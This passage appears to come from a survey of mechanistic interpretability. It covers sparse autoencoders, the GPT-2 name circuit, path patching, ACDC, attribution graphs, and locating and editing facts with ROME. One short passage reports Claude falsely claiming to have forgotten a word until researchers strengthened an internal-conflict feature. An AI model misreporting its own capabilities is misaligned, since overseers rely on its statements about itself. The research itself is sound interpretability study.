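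Some differences are failures. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4 percent of them when it could use 20 entries per input, and 23.4 percent when it could use 50. For a real language model, nobody has the list of true features needed to detect such a mistake. Researchers can check whether an entry reappears in another run, as the Arabic one did, but Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that reappearance alone does not confirm what the entry means.

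### What the reconstruction leaves out

The dictionaries for Claude may have missed up to 35 percent of the variance in the activations. This error complicates experiments as well as descriptions. A researcher who edits an entry and passes the reconstruction to the next layer also leaves out whatever the dictionary missed, so any change in the output could come from the edit or from the omission.

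The usual remedy is to keep the original vector and add only the intended change:

x′ = x + (new activation − old activation) × dᵢ

Cunningham and colleagues already edited activations in this way. The second row of the earlier table shows the effect. The vector contains the first and second features, each at strength 1, and the encoder outputs 0.5 for each. Suppose a researcher wants to remove the first feature.

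| Method | First feature afterwards | Second feature afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Intended result | 0 | 1 |
| Edit the reconstruction | 0 | 0.5 |
| Edit the original vector | 0.5 | 1 |

Editing the reconstruction damages the second feature. Editing the original activation avoids this but removes only half of the first feature, because the encoder underestimated it. If the model's behaviour then stays the same, the first feature may have been irrelevant, or the remaining half may have been enough to produce the behaviour.

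An edit can control a model's answers without revealing how the model reaches them when nobody interferes. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from 2024 in which a direction combined two parts. One part tracked the concept, but no later component used it. The other was normally inactive but would change the output if activated. Patching the combined direction carried the signal from the first part to the second, which changed the model's answer through a route it does not ordinarily use.

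### Features that are not straight lines

Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that a feature is a direction and its strength is a distance along that direction. But the network that added numbers modulo 113 placed the numbers around circles and represented them by their angles.

A layer might represent the time of day as a point on a clock face. Suppose the dictionary consists of the three directions from before, which point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. The point for 2 o'clock lies halfway between the first two, so the encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), which looks like a mixture of 12 and 4. The vector is identical to the one that two separate features produced earlier, so the autoencoder cannot distinguish the two cases.

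A larger dictionary could have one entry for each hour, with thresholds that keep the entries for neighbouring hours inactive. Every entry would have a clear and correct name, and human raters would probably approve. But the list would not show that 3 o'clock lies between 2 and 4, or that the network can add hours by rotating around a circle. A dictionary with a separate entry for each of the 113 numbers would likewise have hidden the rotation algorithm.

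Researchers have not settled how common such shapes are in large language models. One paper cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues is titled "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear", and other researchers have begun to build dictionaries whose units are planes or curved surfaces instead of single directions. These dictionaries may help where researchers already suspect a circle, but researchers have to decide which shapes to look for. Sparse autoencoders were appealing partly because they required few such decisions in advance.

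### When a dictionary is worth training

The best argument for sparse autoencoders is that they can find properties nobody thought to look for. Someone who trains a probe has to choose the property first and may choose the wrong one. Templeton and colleagues recall a dispute about a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first searched its activations for directions that represented "a black piece is here" and found none. Nanda later showed that the network had directions for "the current player has a piece here" instead.

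Similarly, the researchers say they might not have predicted that an entry for internal conflict would be active in a conversation where Claude claimed to have forgotten a word. When they strengthened that entry, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not actually forget information. A dictionary also has to be trained only once, and finding an entry for a new concept may then take a single well-chosen prompt.

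Kantamneni and colleagues accept that dictionaries may be useful for tasks they did not test, and they mention earlier work in which entries helped identify and remove bias in a classifier. They also cite an attempt to suppress a model's knowledge of bioweapons, in which dictionary entries did worse than simpler methods.

Lamsiyah and colleagues think many of these disagreements come from treating different claims as one. A dictionary may recover known features, have entries that people can describe accurately, match the computation the model uses, or help with a practical task, but it can do one of these without doing the others. Results on practical tasks depend heavily on how researchers set up the comparison. In one study of sentiment classification, an intervention based on dictionary entries improved a standard score by 37 points with one prompt wording and by 3 points with another.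 In a test of steering a model to answer in a chosen language, directions taken directly from the activations scored 84.5, while dictionary entries scored 42.3. But the two methods used different layers, so the dictionary may not be the only reason for the gap.

The survey therefore recommends starting with a well-tuned probe to detect a known property. To control a model's output, it recommends first trying directions taken from the model's activations, which require fewer resources than training a dictionary. A dictionary makes more sense when many people will use it to explore many different questions. For a specific hypothesis about how a model carries out one task, the survey suggests that neurons or attention heads may be better units to study.

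## Tracing a circuit: how GPT-2 chooses the right name

Attention heads are the units in one of the best-known explanations of how a language model carries out a task. The model is GPT-2 small, a version of GPT-2 with about 117 million parameters, and the task is to complete prompts like this one:

When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The natural next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this choice to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Roughly, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

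### Measuring the preference for "Mary"

The researchers measured the model's preference by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of d means the model gives "Mary" eᵈ times the probability of "John". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the average difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of the sentences.

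The model's accuracy is lower than that. It gave the right name an average probability of only 49 percent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small got 79.7 percent of such prompts right. The model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank a word like "the" above both. The circuit explains how the model chooses between the two names, but not why it predicts a name at all.

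### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching does not separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads. If head A adds 2 to the logit difference directly and another 1 through head B, overwriting A's output removes all 3. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the direct effect, which is 2 in this example. The method requires a second prompt in which no name is repeated, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to".

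1. Run the model on both prompts and save all activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt again, but take head A's output from the three-name prompt and hold all other heads at their original outputs.
3. Record what now reaches the receiver, which can be the model's final vector or the input of a later head.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, give the receiver the recorded value, and let everything after it respond normally.
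5. Compare the logit difference with its original value.

Because head B stays fixed in step 2, A cannot act through it. But the feedforward blocks can still change in that step, so a "direct" path may run through them.

### The seven classes of heads

The table lists the heads in roughly the order the model uses them. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero, and the S in "S-Inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

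| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Records that the previous word was "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
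| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Turns the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Final "to" | Varies | Take over if the Name Movers fail |

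The researchers worked backwards from the output. Path patching from each head to the final vector showed that three heads contributed strongly to the logit difference. These heads gave "Mary" an average of 59 percent of their attention, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check this, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through each head's weights and converted the results into logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

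Two other heads instead lowered the logit of the name they attended to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The researchers next had to explain why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". A head sets its attention by comparing a query vector from the position it is updating with a key vector from each position it can attend to. The researchers used path patching to find which heads affect the Name Movers' queries, and identified the four S-Inhibition heads. Without the normal signal from these heads, the Name Movers paid more attention to the first "John".

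That signal encodes both which name to avoid and which position to avoid. The researchers separated the two by patching in the S-Inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the name alone reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position alone reduced it to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Reversing both reduced it to −3.16. The model therefore depends more on a pointer to the repeated name's first position than on the name itself.

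The pointer comes from heads that are active at the second "John". Duplicate Token heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads rely on the Previous Token heads, which have marked "went" as the word after the first "John", and use that mark to attend to "went". In other texts, this mechanism helps a model continue a repeated phrase by predicting the word that followed last time. Here the model uses it to locate a repetition, but Wang and colleagues did not work out how. A head's usual function therefore doesn't reliably predict what it does in a particular circuit.

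The researchers disabled all three Name Movers at once to see whether they had missed anything. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. The researchers classed eight of these heads as Backup Name Movers, using a threshold they call arbitrary. Four behaved much like ordinary Name Movers even before the three were disabled, while others attended equally to both names or favoured "John". The backups may exist because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

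### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when every head outside circuit C is replaced by its average activation over three-name sentences. For the whole model M, F(M) = 3.56.

A circuit is faithful if its score, F(C), is close to the full model's score, F(M). The difference was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's performance. This result relied partly on the feedforward blocks, all of which the researchers left in place. When they removed every feedforward block after the first, the model could not do the task.

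A faithful circuit can still leave out redundant parts of the model. Suppose a model contains two copies of a circuit and either is enough for the task. A description of one copy would be perfectly faithful, but if we disabled that copy, the model would still succeed when the description implies it should fail. A circuit is therefore complete only if, for every set K of its heads, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K).

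With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so the researchers tested a sample. The differences were small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers added heads to K one at a time to maximize the difference, it reached 3.09, nearly the size of the model's preference for "Mary". These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain why removing them had this effect.

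A circuit is minimal if every head in it matters. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads such that removing v along with K gives a clearly different F than removing K alone. Every head passed this test, but for some the change was only about 1 percent of the original logit difference.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads scored better on faithfulness than the full circuit, coming within 0.1 of F(M). It did clearly worse on completeness when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but their targeted search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

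The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating both names should make it choose the wrong one more often. The researchers added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two mentions of John. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so adding a sentence did not alone cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

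### Automating the search with ACDC

Finding the circuit took a long series of patching experiments. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated these experiments with an algorithm called ACDC. The user supplies prompts that elicit the behaviour, altered prompts that do not, and a threshold τ. ACDC treats the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges.

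1. Start with the whole graph and go through the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value from the altered prompt.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities are from those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
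5. Continue with the next incoming edge, and then with the next node.

With τ = 0.01, for example, an edge is removed if its removal raises the divergence from 0.120 to 0.125, but kept if the divergence would rise to 0.150. Each comparison is with the graph as pruned so far, so many small increases in divergence can add up to a large one. The order of removal can also matter, as it did in one experiment.

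ACDC's best-known result is on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and they included all five types of component in the hand-made circuit. On the name task, ACDC also recovered heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. But it found the Negative Name Movers only at very small thresholds, because it removes components that don't improve the model's performance and so tends to discard those that reduce it.

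The results depended heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that other researchers had built to run a known algorithm. It did badly on both when it used activations from altered prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it used zeros. GPT-2 has no known correct circuit to check the results against. The hand-made name circuit has 1,041 edges, and Conmy and colleagues think hand-made circuits like it probably include some unnecessary edges and miss important ones, so an algorithm that reproduces such a circuit may also reproduce its errors.

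The name circuit is now so well known that it is a poor test for AI agents. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes GPT-5's description of it, which refers to the "canonical heads" in published work. The model was evidently recalling the literature, and not very accurately. The description attributes the research to Anthropic, although the researchers worked at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. It also has the S-Inhibition heads suppressing the logit of "John", when they actually redirect the Name Movers' attention.

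### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

GPT-2 small was already tiny by the standards of 2022. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same techniques on Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They used multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68 percent of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 percent, about the same as guessing. The researchers studied only how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to its letter, not how it identifies that answer.

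The components were relatively easy to find. A total of 45 attention heads and feedforward blocks accounted for 80 percent of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter's logit. When the researchers replaced the activations of all 45 with those from a prompt with a different answer, the model mostly gave that prompt's letter. The most interesting components were the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. They depend on information from earlier heads that attend to the text of the correct answer.

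To find out how a correct letter head attends to the right letter, Lieberum and colleagues compressed its queries and keys to three dimensions, with no loss of performance. The keys for the four letters formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query for a given answer pointed towards the matching corner. The researchers guessed that these directions stood for "first item in a list", "second item" and so on.

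If this was right, the choice of labels should not matter. Changing the punctuation between the answers or removing the introductory sentence made no difference. But when the researchers replaced A to D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the "correct letter" heads hardly attended to the labels.

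The heads therefore seem to combine general information about position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a few lines of pseudocode for the heads but warned that its variable names were only roughly right. They could not say what the heads would do with labels such as 1, 2, C and D. Locating the important heads in a large model had proved easier than describing what they respond to.

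### Patches that create an effect

The Chinchilla study looked for meaning in directions within a head's activations, and researchers often test such directions by patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the model's output as expected even if the model does not normally use the direction.

Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input x. Its three hidden units have activations (x, 0, x), and the output is the sum of these activations weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The first unit varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, because its activation is always 0. The output therefore comes entirely from the third unit.

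Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units. The patch raises both units by 2, so the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 0×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit. This happens because the disconnected unit differs between the two runs, and patching along this direction adds half of that difference to the dormant unit.

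Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small when they looked for the signal for the names' positions. They used gradients to find a direction that, when patched, makes the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They searched once in the feedforward block of layer 8, which contributes little to the name circuit, and once in the residual stream after that layer.

| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that changed |
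|---|---|---|
| The whole feedforward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The best direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100 percent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. In the feedforward block, patching a single direction had a large effect, although patching the whole block had none. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of that effect, but the direction in the residual stream kept most of its own.

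Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this test also rejects correct explanations. When they removed the disconnected part of the third unit's direction in the small network, the patch produced an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, they did not rescale the remainder to length 1, as the formula for patching along a direction requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 for both this direction and the misleading one. Either way, the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the directions' roles.

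Wu and colleagues' objection to the evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. They regard changing 4.2 percent of answers as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the logit difference can fall by half when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, a change nobody would notice. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the measure by arguing that several components contribute to the answer, so three with an effect of this size would together change it.

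Both groups agree that the direction in the residual stream is real. Wu and colleagues traced its information mainly to the attention heads of layer 8, but could not locate it in any single head. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, which Wang and colleagues had named, mattered most, yet intervening on a direction across only those two changed the answer as intended less than 20 percent of the time. The circuit diagram may therefore attribute to a few heads a function that is spread across the whole layer.

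### The score depends on the test

The circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how researchers measure it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit by ablation, including whether to disable components or single connections, what to replace them with, and at which words to do it. The seven earlier studies they compared each used a different combination, and seemingly minor changes often led to very different scores.

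Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by disabling whole heads. Suppose a circuit diagram shows head A influencing B and B influencing C, while in the model A also influences C directly. If we disable only the heads outside the diagram, the direct connection from A to C keeps working and may help the circuit pass the test. Cutting every connection missing from the diagram is a stricter test.

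The replacement values also affect the result. Averages over three-name sentences preserve what those sentences have in common, including the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the right name. Zeros remove that information, so the circuit must also predict that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. A score of "87 percent faithful" therefore means little unless we know what the researchers disabled and what they replaced it with.

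### Attribution graphs

A circuit of attention heads shows where information flows but often not what the information is. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which builds circuits from learned features instead. It learns these features with transcoders. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses only a few dictionary entries at a time, but it predicts a feedforward block's output from the block's input. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, an entry active in one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later blocks.

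Substituting transcoders for all the feedforward blocks gives a replacement model, which is easier to read than the original but only approximates it. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the paper, the largest version had the same most likely next token as the original model on 50 percent of prompts.

To explain one output, researchers run the model on the prompt and then hold its attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had in that run. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, everything between the features is then linear, so the direct effect of feature s on feature t is a simple product:

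effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

A feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. These contributions form the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, Anthropic's open-source software, also lists error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoders did not reproduce. Researchers then drop the weak edges and group related features by hand.

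Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin". A weaker path led directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer. Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* highlights that Claude also used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

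These examples are successes, but the researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs "partially" reveal a model's steps.

Holding the attention patterns fixed would also leave out the most important step in the name circuit. GPT-2 chooses "Mary" because the S-Inhibition heads change where the Name Movers attend. A graph with fixed attention would show information passing from "Mary" to the output, but it would not show why the Name Movers attend to "Mary".

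*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), one of several extensions of the method that year, traces only the differences between a base model and a version trained to reason. One case study examined the word "Wait", which the reasoning model writes when it reconsiders. The features that contributed most to the word were ones that promote words of this kind. This identifies the last step in producing "Wait", but not what made the model reconsider.

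*DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to image generators. In one model, the researchers used a graph to choose which features to change when correcting a colour bias. This worked more often, and ruined the object less often, than choosing features that tended to be active together, but it still ruined a third of the objects.

Grouping and naming the features is still slow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model for this and compares its groups with 15 reference graphs for a single model. The method ignores which layer and word a feature belongs to, and how features influence one another, though people rely on all of this information when they trace circuits.

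## Locating a stored fact and trying to edit it

When Anthropic's researchers replaced Claude's Texas features with California ones, they changed one answer in one run. Changing an answer permanently means changing the weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) located facts in GPT-2 XL and then rewrote them. A year later, other researchers found that knowing where a network holds a fact was almost no help in choosing where to edit it, though it seems obvious that it should be.

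### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues' method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching in which the second prompt is a damaged copy of the first. For example, the first prompt might be "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model will probably give a wrong answer.
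3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved vector, at one position and one layer, and let everything after it respond.

They repeat the third run for every position and layer. If the probability of "Seattle" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 with one vector restored, that vector has an effect of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject ("Needle"), in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. The researchers also restored only the feedforward blocks' contributions at that token, in ten neighbouring layers at a time. This recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 when they did the same for attention. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising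 because the model computes its answer from them.

Meng and colleagues concluded that feedforward blocks in the middle layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add what the model has memorised about it. Attention heads in later layers then copy this information to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Rewriting one fact

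A feedforward block first computes its neurons' activations, k, and then multiplies them by a matrix W to produce its output. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that returns a value, Wk, for each key k. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they need a new matrix that returns a new value v\* for the Space Needle's key k\* and changes as little as possible for other keys. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), uses this formula:

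Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- The key k\* is the average of the neurons' activations at "Needle" when the name follows various short random texts.
- The value v\* is the output that makes the model say "Paris". The researchers find it with gradients, and penalise changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
- The difference v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the output they want and the output the block gives now.
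- The matrix C records how strongly the neurons are active, separately and together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. Its inverse steers the edit away from patterns that are common in ordinary text.
- The denominator scales the change so that Ŵk\* is exactly v\*.

Suppose a block has two uncorrelated neurons, the first with nine times the average squared activation of the second, and k\* = (1, 1). The edit shifts the output by 10 percent of the gap for a text that activates only the first neuron, and by 90 percent for a text that activates only the second. Without C, both shifts would be 50 percent. The edit therefore relies mainly on the neuron that is less active on ordinary text. "Rank one" means that the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, so it can move the block's output in only one direction.

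The researchers tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements they compiled for the test. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL, in percent. The first two columns show how often the model assigned a higher probability to the new, false answer than to the true one. The third shows how often it still assigned a higher probability to the true answer for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

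| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

In one example, the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still gave the same field as before for another physicist, Robert Millikan.

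Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. But they had compared averages over many facts, and two averages can peak in similar places even if the tracing result for a particular fact doesn't predict where editing that fact will work best.

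### Comparing fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore made the comparison separately for each fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts from CounterFact that the model completed correctly. Causal tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method, MEMIT, normally edit.

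For each fact, the researchers measured the tracing effect at every layer, then tried editing at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability p of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raises p from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. If the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it, scores should be higher where the tracing effect is stronger. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

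The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in scores they could explain from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect, and from both together. They repeated this for four editing methods and five tasks, including erasing a fact. These are some of the results:

| Task | Editing method | Layer | Tracing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact | ROME | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
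| Insert a false fact | Fine-tuning five layers | 77.5% | 5.5% | 77.7% |
| Erase a fact | MEMIT, over five layers | 92.5% | 1.9% | 92.5% |
| Give the right answer despite noise | Fine-tuning five layers | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% |

The last row shows the largest contribution from tracing in any combination, 3.2 percentage points beyond what the layer already explained.

The 94.7 percent is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last. Choosing a layer mostly meant avoiding the last one, which left little other variation for tracing to explain. The main finding still held when the researchers scored ROME on paraphrases. The layer then explained only 27.9 percent of the variation, which left tracing much more to explain, but tracing added just 2.4 percentage points. The results were similar with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset,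 and with a method that locates facts by setting activations to zero.

### Why the location made so little difference

Hase and colleagues think that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing finds the activations that carry a fact while the model processes a sentence, and an activation can carry information that an earlier layer put there. An editor needs to know where a change in the weights will best override the fact. The last row of the table somewhat supports this explanation, because that task uses the same noisy input as causal tracing. But even there tracing explained very little, and the researchers suspect deeper reasons.

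Another possibility is that facts are spread over so many layers that an edit almost anywhere changes part of what the model has stored. Earlier work had found that information about a subject builds up gradually across layers. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, tracing added only 0.2 points to what the layer explained, so the spread of facts across layers cannot be the whole reason.

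Hase and colleagues suggest instead that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, and that many layers could store a fact even if only some do. This resembles the conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. Meng and colleagues based that conjecture on a finding that reordering a transformer's layers barely affects its behaviour, but Hase and colleagues say that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

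If an edit in one part of a model can override a fact stored in another, the edit's success is a poor test of where the fact is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025) provide the most direct evidence for this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, although they studied truthfulness, not stored facts. They applied a known method to a model with 1,024 attention heads. The method uses probes to select 16 heads, then shifts their outputs towards truthful answers. With this method, editing the selected heads worked far better than editing random ones, which seemed to show that the selected heads were special.

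Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing 16 random heads often worked as well as editing the selected heads, and about as well as editing all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were just as effective. None of the five had stood out in the probes. The selected heads did slightly better only on multiple-choice questions.

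ROME also finds v\* by optimisation, so an edit at a layer may succeed simply because a suitable signal from there can reach the output. Similarly, the misleading patches in GPT-2's name circuit changed the answer through a direction the model did not normally use. The three explanations are compatible, but the evidence for the third is the hardest to dismiss. It also weakens Meng and colleagues' use of successful edits to confirm their tracing results.

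### Related facts after an edit

After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, a model should also place it in France. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, using several thousand edits and six kinds of question. They counted only successful edits and related facts that the model had known beforehand. Average accuracy for ROME and two other methods that change weights ranged from 38 to 66 percent, depending on the model.

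The edits usually carried over to other names for the same subject, but results were much worse on questions that required an inference. After ROME edits, GPT-2 correctly answered 26.5 percent of questions about direct logical consequences, such as whether a person's new sibling also has that person as a sibling. It correctly answered about 38 percent of questions that combined the edited fact with another fact.

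The edits also damaged facts that should have stayed the same. Adding a sibling for the musician Prince, for example, should not change who his mother is, but GPT-2 answered only 37.6 percent of such questions correctly after ROME edits. CounterFact missed this problem because it checks similar subjects, not other facts about the same subject. In a sample of ROME's failures, the model still gave the old answer in only about a quarter of cases, and in the rest it gave a wrong answer or said something like "unknown".

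These failures don't prove that ROME missed the place where the model stores the fact. A model may have memorised "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "the Space Needle is in the United States" separately, in which case even a perfect edit to the first would leave the second unchanged. Meng and colleagues had already noted that "the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs a separate edit.

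Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. They left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On average, this beat ROME by more than 10 points on one model and by 29 on another. The models could evidently draw many of the right conclusions when the fact was in the prompt, but not when ROME had written it into a weight matrix. Repeated edits can also make models collapse or forget other things, according to studies cited in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026).

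### Removing knowledge

Developers may also want to remove knowledge from a model, such as personal data or instructions for making weapons. Researchers call this unlearning, and they have tried to guide it with what they know about the model's internal mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, but they blame the way it selects components by how much they affect the output. The selected components may only extract a fact that other components have looked up, so editing them can block one route to the answer and leave the knowledge in place.

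Guo and colleagues instead looked for the lookup stage. They trained probes on a dataset of 1,567 athletes in three sports to predict an athlete's sport from the activations in each layer. Where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, the feedforward blocks were presumably adding the sport to the athlete's vector. For facts that don't fall into a few categories, they used path patching to find blocks that feed the components writing out the answer. They then fine-tuned only the selected blocks in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

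In the main test, they edited the model to assign a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. They then retrained it on the true sports of half these athletes and asked it about the other half. One athlete's sport can't be inferred from another's, so any recovery suggests that the model still held the knowledge. After edits guided by causal tracing, retraining recovered up to 63 percent of the supposedly forgotten information, compared with about 20 percent after edits to the lookup blocks. Only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions.

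This is good evidence that a better account of the mechanism can improve an edit, but the advantage did not appear in every case. For example, when the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, most ways of choosing which components to edit worked about equally well. The retraining test was informative only for the task with selected athletes, because in the other tasks the facts were either too easy or too hard to relearn, regardless of which components the researchers had edited.

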